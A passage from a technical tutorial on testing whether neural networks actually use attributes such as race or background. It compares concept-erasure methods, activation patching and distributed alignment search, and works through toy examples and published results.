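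When the readout is a single weighted sum, w·h + b, the tester can predict the result without running the experiment. Mean projection and LEACE both move the activation along d, so the output changes by w·d times an example-dependent number, and doesn't change if w·d = 0. The experiment is more informative when several nonlinear layers follow the edited one.

### What a null result supports

Suppose that after the erasure a new linear probe fails on held-out data and the suppressed model's outputs barely change, while the same erasure changes the twin model's outputs substantially. The tester can then conclude that, on this kind of data, the suppressed model's readout does not need the linearly decodable trace of the attribute at that layer. This conclusion is much stronger than a probe alone could support, but it does not show that the model makes no use of the attribute.

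In one of Jiang's experiments, a small Mamba network had to report whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones so far, and INLP was used to erase that same parity. In one run, INLP had to remove 23 directions to bring a new probe at the last layer down to 51.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The network still solved the task. Since parity was the correct answer, it must have survived in a nonlinear form that the rest of the network could still use.

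Nonlinear erasers can narrow this gap. After applying one, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried three other types of nonlinear probe on biographies. They predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common gender, and accuracy on profession stayed above 73%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) suggests the stricter check of whether a flexible classifier can fit its own training examples after erasure. If it can't, the groups probably overlap closely. The classifier must not be too flexible, because it could then memorise any set of distinct points.

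Later layers may also recover what the eraser removed, as happened with the background in DINOv2. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A null result at an early layer may therefore mean only that later layers restored the attribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns about redundant copies and alternative pathways.

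The *LEACE* paper deals with this by erasing the attribute at every layer in turn. It fits an eraser to the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, fits another eraser there, and so on. Erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss of the language model LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Another eraser, which is equivalent to mean projection for two-valued attributes, raised it to 3.24. The paper attributes the larger increase to greater damage to other features.

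If erasing an attribute at a late layer has no effect, the attribute may still have mattered earlier. Erasing phrase markers from BERT's last layer had almost no effect, but when the words were hidden, erasing the markers from some of the middle layers made word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network may process phrase boundaries before the last layer.

If erasing a suppressed attribute doesn't change the output, that result is most conclusive at the last hidden layer of a network with a linear readout, because no later layer can compensate for the erasure. There, the output stays the same only if the attribute groups already had the same average score. The attribute could still raise scores for one task label and lower them equally for the other, since these effects would cancel in the average. Repeating the erasure separately within each task label would reveal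 them.

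## When erasure gives the wrong verdict

An eraser can cause an amnesic test to give the wrong result in two ways. If it deletes task information along with the attribute, the output changes even when the readout never used the attribute, so the test gives a false positive. If it leaves the attribute in a form that later layers can still read, the output stays the same even when the attribute is used, so the test gives a false negative.

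### Why a probe leans on task features

INLP deletes whatever direction its probe uses, so it works properly only if the probe uses the attribute's own features. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe with the widest margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example, can use task features even when the attribute's own features would be enough. This happens if the task features also predict the attribute for the few examples nearest the boundary of a clean probe, one that uses only the attribute's features.

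The proof rotates the clean probe by a small angle θ towards the task features. Take an example at distance m from the boundary whose task features agree with its attribute by an amount t. After the rotation, its distance is

m cos θ + t sin θ.

For small θ, the first term shrinks by about mθ²/2 while the second adds about tθ, so the nearest examples move further from the boundary. The other examples started further away, so a small enough θ keeps them outside the old margin. The clean probe therefore never has the widest margin. Logistic regression also tends away from the clean probe because, on separable data and under mild conditions, long training brings it to the widest-margin direction.

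Four examples show how this affects erasure. Each has a task feature p, whose sign gives the task label, and an attribute feature g, whose sign gives the attribute. The readout outputs p, so it does not use the attribute.

| Example | p | g | Widest-margin probe: (p + g)/√2 | Output before INLP: p | Output after one round: (p − g)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | 0 |
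| C | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | −1 | −2 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −1.41 | 1 | 2 |

The tilted probe beats a probe that reads g alone because its margin is 1.41 rather than 1. Projecting out the tilted probe's direction leaves the readout with no prediction for A and B and makes its output depend on g, which it did not before. A new probe can still classify C and D, so INLP runs a second round and deletes everything. Label and attribute agree in exactly half of these examples, so balancing the data doesn't always produce a probe that reads only g.

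### A test on classifiers that had no reason to use the attribute

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens outside the theorem's assumptions. They trained clean classifiers, like those behind the spuriousness score, on examples with a single value of the attribute. They then froze each classifier and applied INLP, fitted on data with a chosen κ, the share of examples in which attribute and label agree. A sound eraser should not have changed the classifiers' accuracy.

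On the synthetic task of detecting number words, with sentence length as the attribute, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every value of κ, and sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the attribute, INLP reduced accuracy to chance at every κ except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% when the data was correlated. Under amnesic probing, all these classifiers would have counted as using the attribute.

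Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops does not solve the problem. On the synthetic task with κ at 0.8, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than in the original classifier. As in the table above, the edit had mixed the attribute into features that the readout used.

The control with random directions would probably not catch this error. Removing a few random directions from a large layer rarely removes the task signal, whereas INLP targets that signal when its probe relies on task features. Refitting on balanced data is a better check, and the MultiNLI result at κ = 0.5 suggests that it often works. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* found that correlation also hurts a very different eraser, which minimises a nonlinear measure of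 dependence. In experiments that varied the share of tweets in African-American English within each sentiment class, hiding race lowered sentiment accuracy more as the imbalance grew.

### Reading an attribute and moving with it

Erasure can give a false alarm even when the attribute and the task are uncorrelated. In the toy network with activation (a + s, s) and output h₁ − h₂ = a, INLP changes the output first to a + s and then to 0, while mean projection and LEACE leave it at a, as shown in the earlier comparison of erasers.

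The erasers give different results because the best direction for reading an attribute can differ from the direction in which activations change with it. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this distinction for brain recordings in 2014, calling the reading direction a filter and the direction of change a pattern. In the toy network, the pattern is (1, 1) and the filter is (0, 1). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) states the general requirement that a filter must be at right angles to the distracting signal and must respond to the attribute's own direction. The filter (0, 1) meets both conditions in the toy network, where the distracting signal is (1, 0).

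Erasure depends on the pattern. Suppose the activation is sv plus a part uncorrelated with s, and an eraser measures the attribute along q and subtracts it along r:

h′ = h − (q·h) r.

As Fel and colleagues show, the covariance between the edited activation and s is then proportional to

v − (q·v) r,

which is zero only if r is parallel to v. In the toy network, INLP and LEACE both measure along (0, 1). INLP also subtracts along (0, 1), which leaves (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), so the first unit still carries s and the readout has lost the copy it used to cancel it. LEACE subtracts along (1, 1) and leaves nothing. In the example with p and g, too, the filter is (1, 1) but the groups' means differ only in g, so mean projection and LEACE both preserve the output p.

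In language models, the two directions can be far apart. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 linear probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The pattern was almost the same as the difference of means (median cosine 0.99), but the median cosine between the probe's weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. At those values, projecting out the probe's direction would leave 95 to 97% of the distance between the group means, which helps explain why INLP needs so many rounds. The probe's direction also depended more on the training examples. The two least similar of five versions of a probe had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

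Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the BERT experiment with different erasers, and only some of the conclusions held. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags with INLP lowered word prediction accuracy by 16 points for nouns and 10 for verbs. With LEACE, accuracy rose by about a point for nouns and did not change for verbs, so INLP probably lowered it by damaging other information. For determiners, INLP, mean projection and LEACE all lowered accuracy by at least 67 points, which is much stronger evidence that BERT uses the erased information. However, some categories seem to contain very few examples, since accuracy on pronouns fell from 100% to exactly 50% with all three methods.

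### How an attribute survives with equal means

LEACE avoids these false alarms when the fitting data are balanced, but it can miss cases where the model does use the feature. In the DINOv2 experiment described earlier, LEACE at block 9 hid the background from linear probes much better than from nonlinear ones, and linear probes could decode it again within two layers.

Information about the background had moved from the means of the activations to their covariances. The covariance also encodes s in the earlier example h = (u, su), where the two coordinates move together when s = +1 and in opposite directions when s = −1. LEACE leaves h unchanged because the group means are already equal. If the readout recovers s with absolute values, as shown earlier, its output is the same before and after erasure, so amnesic probing would indicate that the model does not use s.

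In DINOv2, the activations for land and water had the same mean at block 9 but varied along different directions. A nonlinear probe given only the two main directions of variation still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

Ordinary ReLU units produce such codes without being trained to. Take a unit that computes ReLU(a + b), where b = ±1 is the attribute and a is a task feature equal to 3 or −3. If a is 3, the unit outputs 4 or 2 depending on b. If a is −3, it outputs 0 either way. A linear eraser can subtract only the average response to b, which is half the response at a = 3. Afterwards the unit's output rises with b when a is 3 and falls with b when a is −3. The mean output is now the same for both values of b, but anyone who knows a can still recover b.

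Fel and colleagues studied whether the rest of the network can actually use this code. Their small residual network had one ReLU block before the erasure and one after it. They kept training the network while refitting a linear eraser at regular intervals. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the attribute and 0.652 without it.

When the eraser was refit at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network had time to rebuild a linear code for the attribute, which new probes read with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. A fresh erasure then lowered accuracy to about 0.50, well below what the network could have achieved without the attribute, because the rebuilt code shared its direction with task features. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, linear probes had an R² of at most 0.014, and a fresh erasure left accuracy at 0.80. Yet the network was using the attribute almost perfectly, and a nonlinear probe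 could read it with an R² of 0.99. An amnesic test with this eraser would have overstated the network's reliance on the attribute with the less frequent refits and missed it with the more frequent ones. These results come from a single training run.

The nonlinear code was already readable just after the first erasure, with an R² of 0.98. With further training, the code grew stronger and the later block learned to read it. The usual amnesic test freezes the network, so a nonlinear trace will remain after the edit, but the later layers may never have learned to use it. They are more likely to have learned it if training repeatedly removed linear traces of the attribute, since that training rewards any later layer that learns the nonlinear code. When Fel and colleagues replaced the later block with a linear readout, the code survived but accuracy fell to 0.50, because a linear readout cannot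 use a nonlinear trace in the last hidden layer.

### Whether nonlinear erasers solve the problem

An eraser that also removed nonlinear traces would close this gap, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this still largely an open problem. In the Obliviator team's tests on gender and race in text, the best competing method left the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Obliviator came close to chance by repeatedly transforming the activations until their dependence on the attribute, according to a kernel-based measure, was near zero.

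*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to compress each activation into a code z, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from z and the attribute's value. The loss penalises reconstruction error and dependence between z and the attribute. The paper proves that if reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the attribute, z contains everything in the activation except the attribute. Training on finite data may not meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else the activation encodes. If it isn't, no method can hide the attribute and keep all the other information, because some of that information reveals the attribute.

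How much task accuracy is lost to erasure depends heavily on the method. On BERT activations for biographies, this method preserved about 74% accuracy on profession when gender was predictable at about 56%, close to chance. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator preserved 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. The activations were the same, so the difference of 13 to 18 points comes from the erasure methods. Using the drop in accuracy to measure how much the task depends on gender would therefore give very different results for the two methods.

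These comparisons also train new classifiers on the erased vectors, whereas amnesic probing has to pass the vectors to the original readout, which is often impossible. The code z is not an activation of the original network, and *MANCE* (2026) points out that Obliviator's output may not have the original number of dimensions. MANCE restricts another eraser's edit to the region that natural activations occupy, which reduces damage to other information. For now, nonlinear probes are easier to apply to this test than nonlinear erasers. They can't remove the information a linear eraser leaves, but they can indicate that a null result is unsafe.

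### Copies that the edit does not reach

Even a perfect eraser removes a feature only from the activations it edits. Suppose two token positions each hold s, and a later layer outputs the sign of their sum. Erasing s from either position alone leaves the sum at s instead of 2s, so the output stays the same. Only erasing s from both positions together reveals that the output depends entirely on it. In the medical-notes model described earlier, recorded race was also spread across token positions, nearly unreadable at the last token but readable from the average over all tokens.

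A signal can also extend beyond the direction that an eraser removes at a single position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies when a language model can report that researchers have added a concept's vector to its activations. It compares concepts the model usually detects with concepts it usually misses, and splits each vector into a part along the difference between the two groups' means and a remainder. For the detectable concepts, replacing the part along that difference with one from a missed concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing only the remainder lowered it nearly as much, to 44.4%.

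The remainders have the same mean in both groups by construction, so any linear readout of them also has the same average in both groups. The model may use the remainder nonlinearly, or the swap may have created combinations that rarely occur in the model. In either case, deleting the difference-of-means direction would not have removed everything that detection depends on.

### Scoring the edit itself

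*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring an edit's quality before interpreting its effect on the output. *Completeness* is how fully the edit changed the target attribute, and *selectivity* is how little it changed other properties. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores poorly despite its high selectivity. The scores come from separate validation probes, trained on data in which the properties vary independently.

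They tested BERT on choosing a singular or plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target attribute was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the nearby noun, "keys". These are the best scores at the last layer for two linear erasers and for AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes but pushes the activation towards the opposite value:

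| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Canby and colleagues conclude that erasure is much less reliable than changing the attribute's value. Their completeness score makes erasure look worse than it may be, however. For an attribute with k values, it is

1 − [k/(k − 1)]δ,

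where δ is the distance between the validation probe's probabilities and equal probabilities for every value. Suppose that an eraser removes a two-valued attribute completely, but the validation probe, which has never seen erased activations, still gives one value or the other a probability of 0.9 at random. Its accuracy is 50%, yet δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. A low score can therefore mean that the probe is confidently guessing. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the validation probes may transfer poorly to erased activations, and suggest that the cause lies in erasure itself, since no English sentence has a subject with no grammatical number.

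A probe trained afresh on the erased activations avoids this problem, so completeness should supplement that check, not replace it. Selectivity is the more useful addition because it can reveal collateral damage before the tester looks at the output. The study tested neither mean projection nor LEACE, and it deliberately left the correlations in the data used to fit the edits, so its INLP scores don't show how well erasers work under better conditions.

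### Symptoms, checks and a trial with known answers

Most of these failures leave some trace that the tester can look for:

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe leans on task features | The output changes more when the fitting data are more correlated | Refit on balanced data, and separately within each task label |
| The eraser removes the reading direction only | A new linear probe still succeeds, and the output may depend more on the attribute than before | Repeat with LEACE, and compare the gap between groups before and after |
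| The attribute survives in the covariances | A linear probe fails but a nonlinear one succeeds | Probe later layers for a return of the linear code |
| Copies survive elsewhere | Probes succeed at other token positions or in later layers | Erase at all positions, and at successive layers, together |

Even when every check comes back clean, the tester still doesn't know how large a change in the output should count as use of the attribute. To find out, the tester can run the whole procedure on models whose reliance on the attribute is already known. Kumar and colleagues recommend a classifier that does not use the attribute, since a sound eraser should not make it start using it. The tester can also run the procedure on the positive control described earlier, a model that does use the attribute.

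Training on a single value of the attribute, as Kumar and colleagues did, is a convenient way to build the clean model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the attribute. Such training neither rewards nor penalises using the attribute, so the model may respond unpredictably to a value absent from its training data. Where possible, the tester should check this by changing the attribute in the input, for instance by showing the same bird over both backgrounds.

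With a linear readout, building both models takes no training at all. If the readout is w·h + b and d is the difference between the group means, the gap between the groups' average outputs is w·d. Replacing w with

w + (t − w·d) d/‖d‖²

sets that gap to exactly t. At t = 0 the readout ignores the groups' mean difference, and larger values give it a known amount of reliance on the same activations. The smallest t that the erasure test can distinguish from zero is its sensitivity. If that value is larger than the reliance that would matter in practice, a null result on the suppressed model says very little.

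## Swapping the attribute's value inside the network

Erasure gives the readout an activation with no trace of the attribute, which normal inputs may never produce. For example, every image in Waterbirds has some background. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, instead gives one input the attribute value of another. The tester runs the network on a base input, replaces part of its activation with the same part of a source input's activation, and reads the new output. Because the network produced the replacement value, the activation usually stays closer to normal than it does after erasure.

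With a swap, we can also predict which way the output should move. If a model relies on the background, giving an image of a bird over land the background component from an image of a bird over water should raise the model's score for "water bird", and the reverse swap should lower it. General damage to the layer is unlikely to cause both changes.

In Canby and colleagues' BERT experiment, changing the subject's number worked better than erasing it at every layer they tested, and the more reliable edits also had larger effects on the choice of verb. These edits used a probe rather than a source input to set the new value, so the result supports changing a value in general but isn't specific evidence for swapping.

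### The edit and its controls

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along the attribute's direction in the hidden layer. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the change to the base activation as

Δa = (v·a_source − v·a_base)v,

where a_source and a_base are the two activations. If the base's coordinate along v is 3 and the source's is −1, the edit adds −4v. The base then has the source's coordinate along v and keeps its own values in every direction at right angles to v. The test has five steps:

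1. Choose v, using examples that play no part in the test.
2. Run the network on a base and a source with different attribute values, and store both activations.
3. Add Δa to the base activation.
4. Run the frozen readout on the result.
5. Compare the change in the output with the change that the attribute should cause, and average over many pairs.

One control uses sources with the same attribute value as the base. Any change in the output must then come from other information along v. In the toy network that outputs a + s, a swap along the difference-of-means direction also transfers half of any difference in the task signal a. The swap still gives the right verdict on both toy networks when base and source have the same a, but a swap along the probe's direction gets both wrong.

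Another control makes equally large edits along random directions. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, applied a similar control to six Pythia language models at eight stages of training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every stage (an AUROC of at least 0.990). Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions. The models may still have used the variable, because it may affect the output along a different direction from the probe's.

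### Learning the direction from the outcome

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses v by its effect on the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) motivates it with a small network that should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network's two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

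If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first input's value from the source should change the answer to "true". Copying the first hidden unit fails to do this, because the units become (0.60, 0.94) and add up to only 1.54. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the units become (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, and the answer is "true". The network keeps its inputs separate along directions that each involve both units.

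DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It rotates both activations, swaps their first k coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. The loss measures how far the output is from the one a successful swap should produce, and training changes only the rotation. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. The tester has to choose k, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it too.

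A search this flexible can raise the score even in a network that hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It raised the score when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-dimensional input, but not in small networks. Researchers therefore need to compare a DAS score with the score from an untrained network of the same size.

In another experiment, a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT seemed to represent whether one word entails another, with a perfect score. A further search split this subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words' identities, so the swap may have replaced information about the words themselves rather than the relation between them.

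The same ambiguity affects a study of race by Nguyen and Tan (2025), *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave language models made-up university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more White than Black applicants. They then trained DAS to make the model decide as if the base applicant had the source applicant's name. In 74 to 85% of cases, the decision after the swap matched the one the model made when the base applicant was actually given that name, a higher rate than the baselines achieved.

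Replacing each applicant's component in the learned subspace with an average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 37 to 57%. This is good evidence that the decisions depended on something in the subspace. But the subspace had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, and swapping names changes more than race, so the subspace may also contain other information about names.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

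Emneby and colleagues compared learned directions with probes on an attribute that language models do use. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts asking it to complete a person's year of birth after "19", and took the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. They then swapped the component along one direction between two people's activations, and measured the squared error between the decade the model now predicted, on average, and the actual birth decade of the person whose component was swapped in.

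They tested DAS and two probes, one fitted by ordinary least squares and the other by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They chose the λ that gave the lowest error after the swap.

| Direction | Decoding error | Error after swap | Variance of activations along it | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
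| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decodes the year very well, given that always guessing the average year would produce an error of 1. But swapping the year along the probe's direction leaves an error of 13.7, the same as with no swap. Even the best direction gives only partial control, since its error of 6.4 is equivalent to missing by about 25 years.

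To see why the least-squares probe does so badly, describe each activation by its principal components, directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another. The fit then separates into one small problem per component. If z is an activation's coordinate along a component, f is the birth year, both centred on zero, and n is the number of examples, the weight w minimises

Σ(wz − f)² + λw².

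Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where the covariance is between z and f, and the variance is that of z. Least squares is the case λ = 0. Now take a component unrelated to birth year. In a finite sample its covariance won't be exactly zero, but will typically be about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Dividing by the variance, σ_z², gives a least-squares weight of about

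σ_f / (σ_z √n),

which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

Suppose n is 8,000 and σ_f is 1. A component with σ_z = 0.01 and no real relation to birth year gets a typical weight of 1.12, while a component with σ_z = 2 and a true covariance of 1 with birth year gets 0.25. With λ = 10,000, λ/n is 1.25 and the weights become 0.00009 and 0.19, so the penalty removes almost all of the first weight but keeps most of the second.

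As λ grows further, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a two-valued attribute, the weights then point in the difference-of-means direction. Increasing the penalty therefore gradually turns the probe from the direction that best predicts the attribute towards the direction in which activations change with it. An intermediate λ worked best on birth years.

Part of the least-squares probe's success was overfitting, since it had 4,096 weights and only 8,000 examples. With a fifth of the data held out, its decoding error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. But held-out accuracy doesn't always show whether edits along a probe's directions will work. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the least-squares probe decoded held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet edits along its directions still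 had almost no effect.

Low variance also makes the swap small. Typical differences between people along the least-squares direction are about a twentieth of those along the DAS direction. The null result therefore shows that natural variation along the least-squares direction doesn't drive the output, but a larger artificial push might. Emneby and colleagues also used DAS to search among the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no direction with a real effect.

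Their derivation covers regression on continuous targets, whereas probes for attributes such as race or sex usually use logistic regression. The practical lesson, that the most accurate probe may not give the best direction for a swap, probably still applies.

### Readable but inert, and the reverse

The part of a network that the tester edits matters as much as the direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. This kind of network has one vector, or token, for each patch of the image, plus a summary token that the classifier uses at the end. They swapped whole tokens between images with different numbers of shapes, and trained linear probes to decode the count from the same kinds of token.

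In the last layers, probes could read the count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that token didn't change the answer because the information had arrived too late to reach the summary token. In the middle layers, probes read the count from these tokens much less accurately, yet swapping one could change the answer from 1 to 2 or vice versa, even though the shape was the same in both images. The summary token's count was readable from the middle layers onwards, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

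The late tokens clearly contain decodable information that the network doesn't use. The evidence for the opposite case, information that the network uses but probes can't decode, is weaker. The probes were trained on about 750 images, with vectors of 768 numbers, so they may have missed some of the count. The middle-layer tokens clearly affect the answer, but swapping a whole token moves everything in it, so the effect may come from something other than a stored count. With three or four shapes, the swap also often failed to produce the source's full count.

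Even a single direction can combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to answer deceptively and studied a probe for whether a statement is true. They split the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

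The team then erased features instead of swapping the attribute's value. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists reversed 12.1% of answers. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe reversed 6.1%, although it shifted the probe's score more than three times as much. Removing 16 random features reversed 0.8%.

Removing this probe's entire direction reversed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour, despite the paper's title. The experiment shows that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to its share of that effect. The gap narrowed on statements that the team had not used to rank the features, with 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for features that ranked highly only with the probe.

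### Can a swap create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. In their example, the hidden layer is (x, 0, x) and the readout weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. The readout ignores the first unit and the second is always zero, so only the third normally affects the output. The swap is made along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged. With x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, exactly as if the swap had replaced x. The swap picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes part of it into the second, which the readout does use.

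They report the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, which it does partly by tracking which name came first. They used DAS to learn a direction for this order in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

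| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the next weight matrix discards, and swapping the entire activation did not help. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because information at a given token can't bypass it.

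In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind DAS object that the test in the last row also rejects good directions. In the three-unit example, (0, 0, 1) is the right direction because the third unit carries the signal. But removing the part of it that the readout ignores leaves only a fifth of the effect, so the swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so such a result reflects the network's geometry and is not an illusion.

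Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components share the task, so one that shifts the odds substantially matters even if it can't change the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues had also run an experiment on factual recall, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may have learned only to return the source's answer, and that DAS needs many training pairs and separate test pairs.

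The objection to the last row is correct, so that test can't settle the matter by itself. But the whole-activation swap and the random weights also suggest that the feed-forward block doesn't normally carry this signal to the output. Wu and colleagues reach a similar view of the block, and they also find the name order in the residual stream with their own search, with about 70% accuracy. They disagree mostly about what to call the effect and how to measure it.

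### Swapping a suppressed attribute

The dormant pathway is a particular danger after suppression, because a suppressed network can easily have both a readable attribute that doesn't reach the output and other directions that would change the output if the activation moved along them. The toy network with activation (a + s, s) and readout h₁ − h₂ ignores s. If an input has activation (1.7, 1) and a source that differs only in s has activation (−0.3, −1), swapping just the first unit gives (−0.3, 1) and changes the output from 0.7 to −1.3. The network now appears to use s, but only because the edit separated two effects that normally cancel. Swapping both units leaves the output at 0.7.

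DAS is therefore a poor way to choose the direction in a suppressed model. If DAS is trained to make the output follow the attribute, it may find the first unit. If it is trained to reproduce what the model does when the attribute changes in the input, as in Nguyen and Tan's experiment, any swap that does nothing gets a perfect score in a fully suppressed model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the direction from the gradient of the output. That is useful for steering, but almost any model will respond to such an edit, whether or not it uses the attribute.

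Estimating the direction before looking at the output, as the difference of means on balanced data, is safer. If suppression trained only the readout, the suppressed model and its unsuppressed twin have the same activations, so the tester can make identical swaps in both. If the encoder also changed, the tester needs to estimate the direction separately in each model. Nguyen and Tan found that even without retraining, changing the prompt's format could make their race subspace stop working.

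The tester can also use the twin as a baseline for judging the size of the effect. Suppose that swapping the background moves the twin's score by 2 points and the penalised model's by 0.1, and that same-value and random swaps move neither. The penalised model then relies on that direction about 5% as much as the twin does. As with erasure, the tester should also check each task label separately.

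If matched inputs exist, such as the same bird over both backgrounds, the tester can swap the whole layer's activations. This moves every trace of the attribute, including nonlinear ones that no single direction captures. If all information passes through that layer, the output becomes exactly the source's output, so the swap is equivalent to changing the background in the image and directly measures use as defined at the start. Smaller swaps can then show which layers, tokens or directions are responsible for the effect. If an effect appears when the tester swaps only a small part but disappears when the whole layer is swapped, it probably comes from the edit itself.

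Without matched inputs, the tester has to rely on a chosen direction. If the output changes as predicted, and clearly more than in the controls, the readout probably uses the attribute or something closely tied to it. If the output doesn't change, the result applies only to the attribute's normal variation along that direction, at that layer and token.

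## A worked case: race, sex and age in chest X-ray models

Research on chest X-rays shows how much work it takes to get from finding a readable attribute to showing that a model uses it. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that disease classifiers selectively underdiagnosed under-served groups, labelling sick patients as healthy. Most radiologists believed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race, so it was unclear how race could affect such a classifier.

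Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. On chest X-rays from datasets outside the training data, the networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. Obvious proxies were much less predictive, with an AUROC of 0.55 for body-mass index alone and about 0.65 for a model combining age, sex, disease and body build. The networks still predicted race well from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

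These networks were trained on race labels, so their accuracy shows that the images contain information about race, but not what a disease classifier does with that information. Gichoya and colleagues had not tested whether models use it, but they wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups.

A race predictor may also detect something that is only correlated with race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos. They predicted race much less accurately, apparently by using known confounders.

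### The same probe result without any medical training

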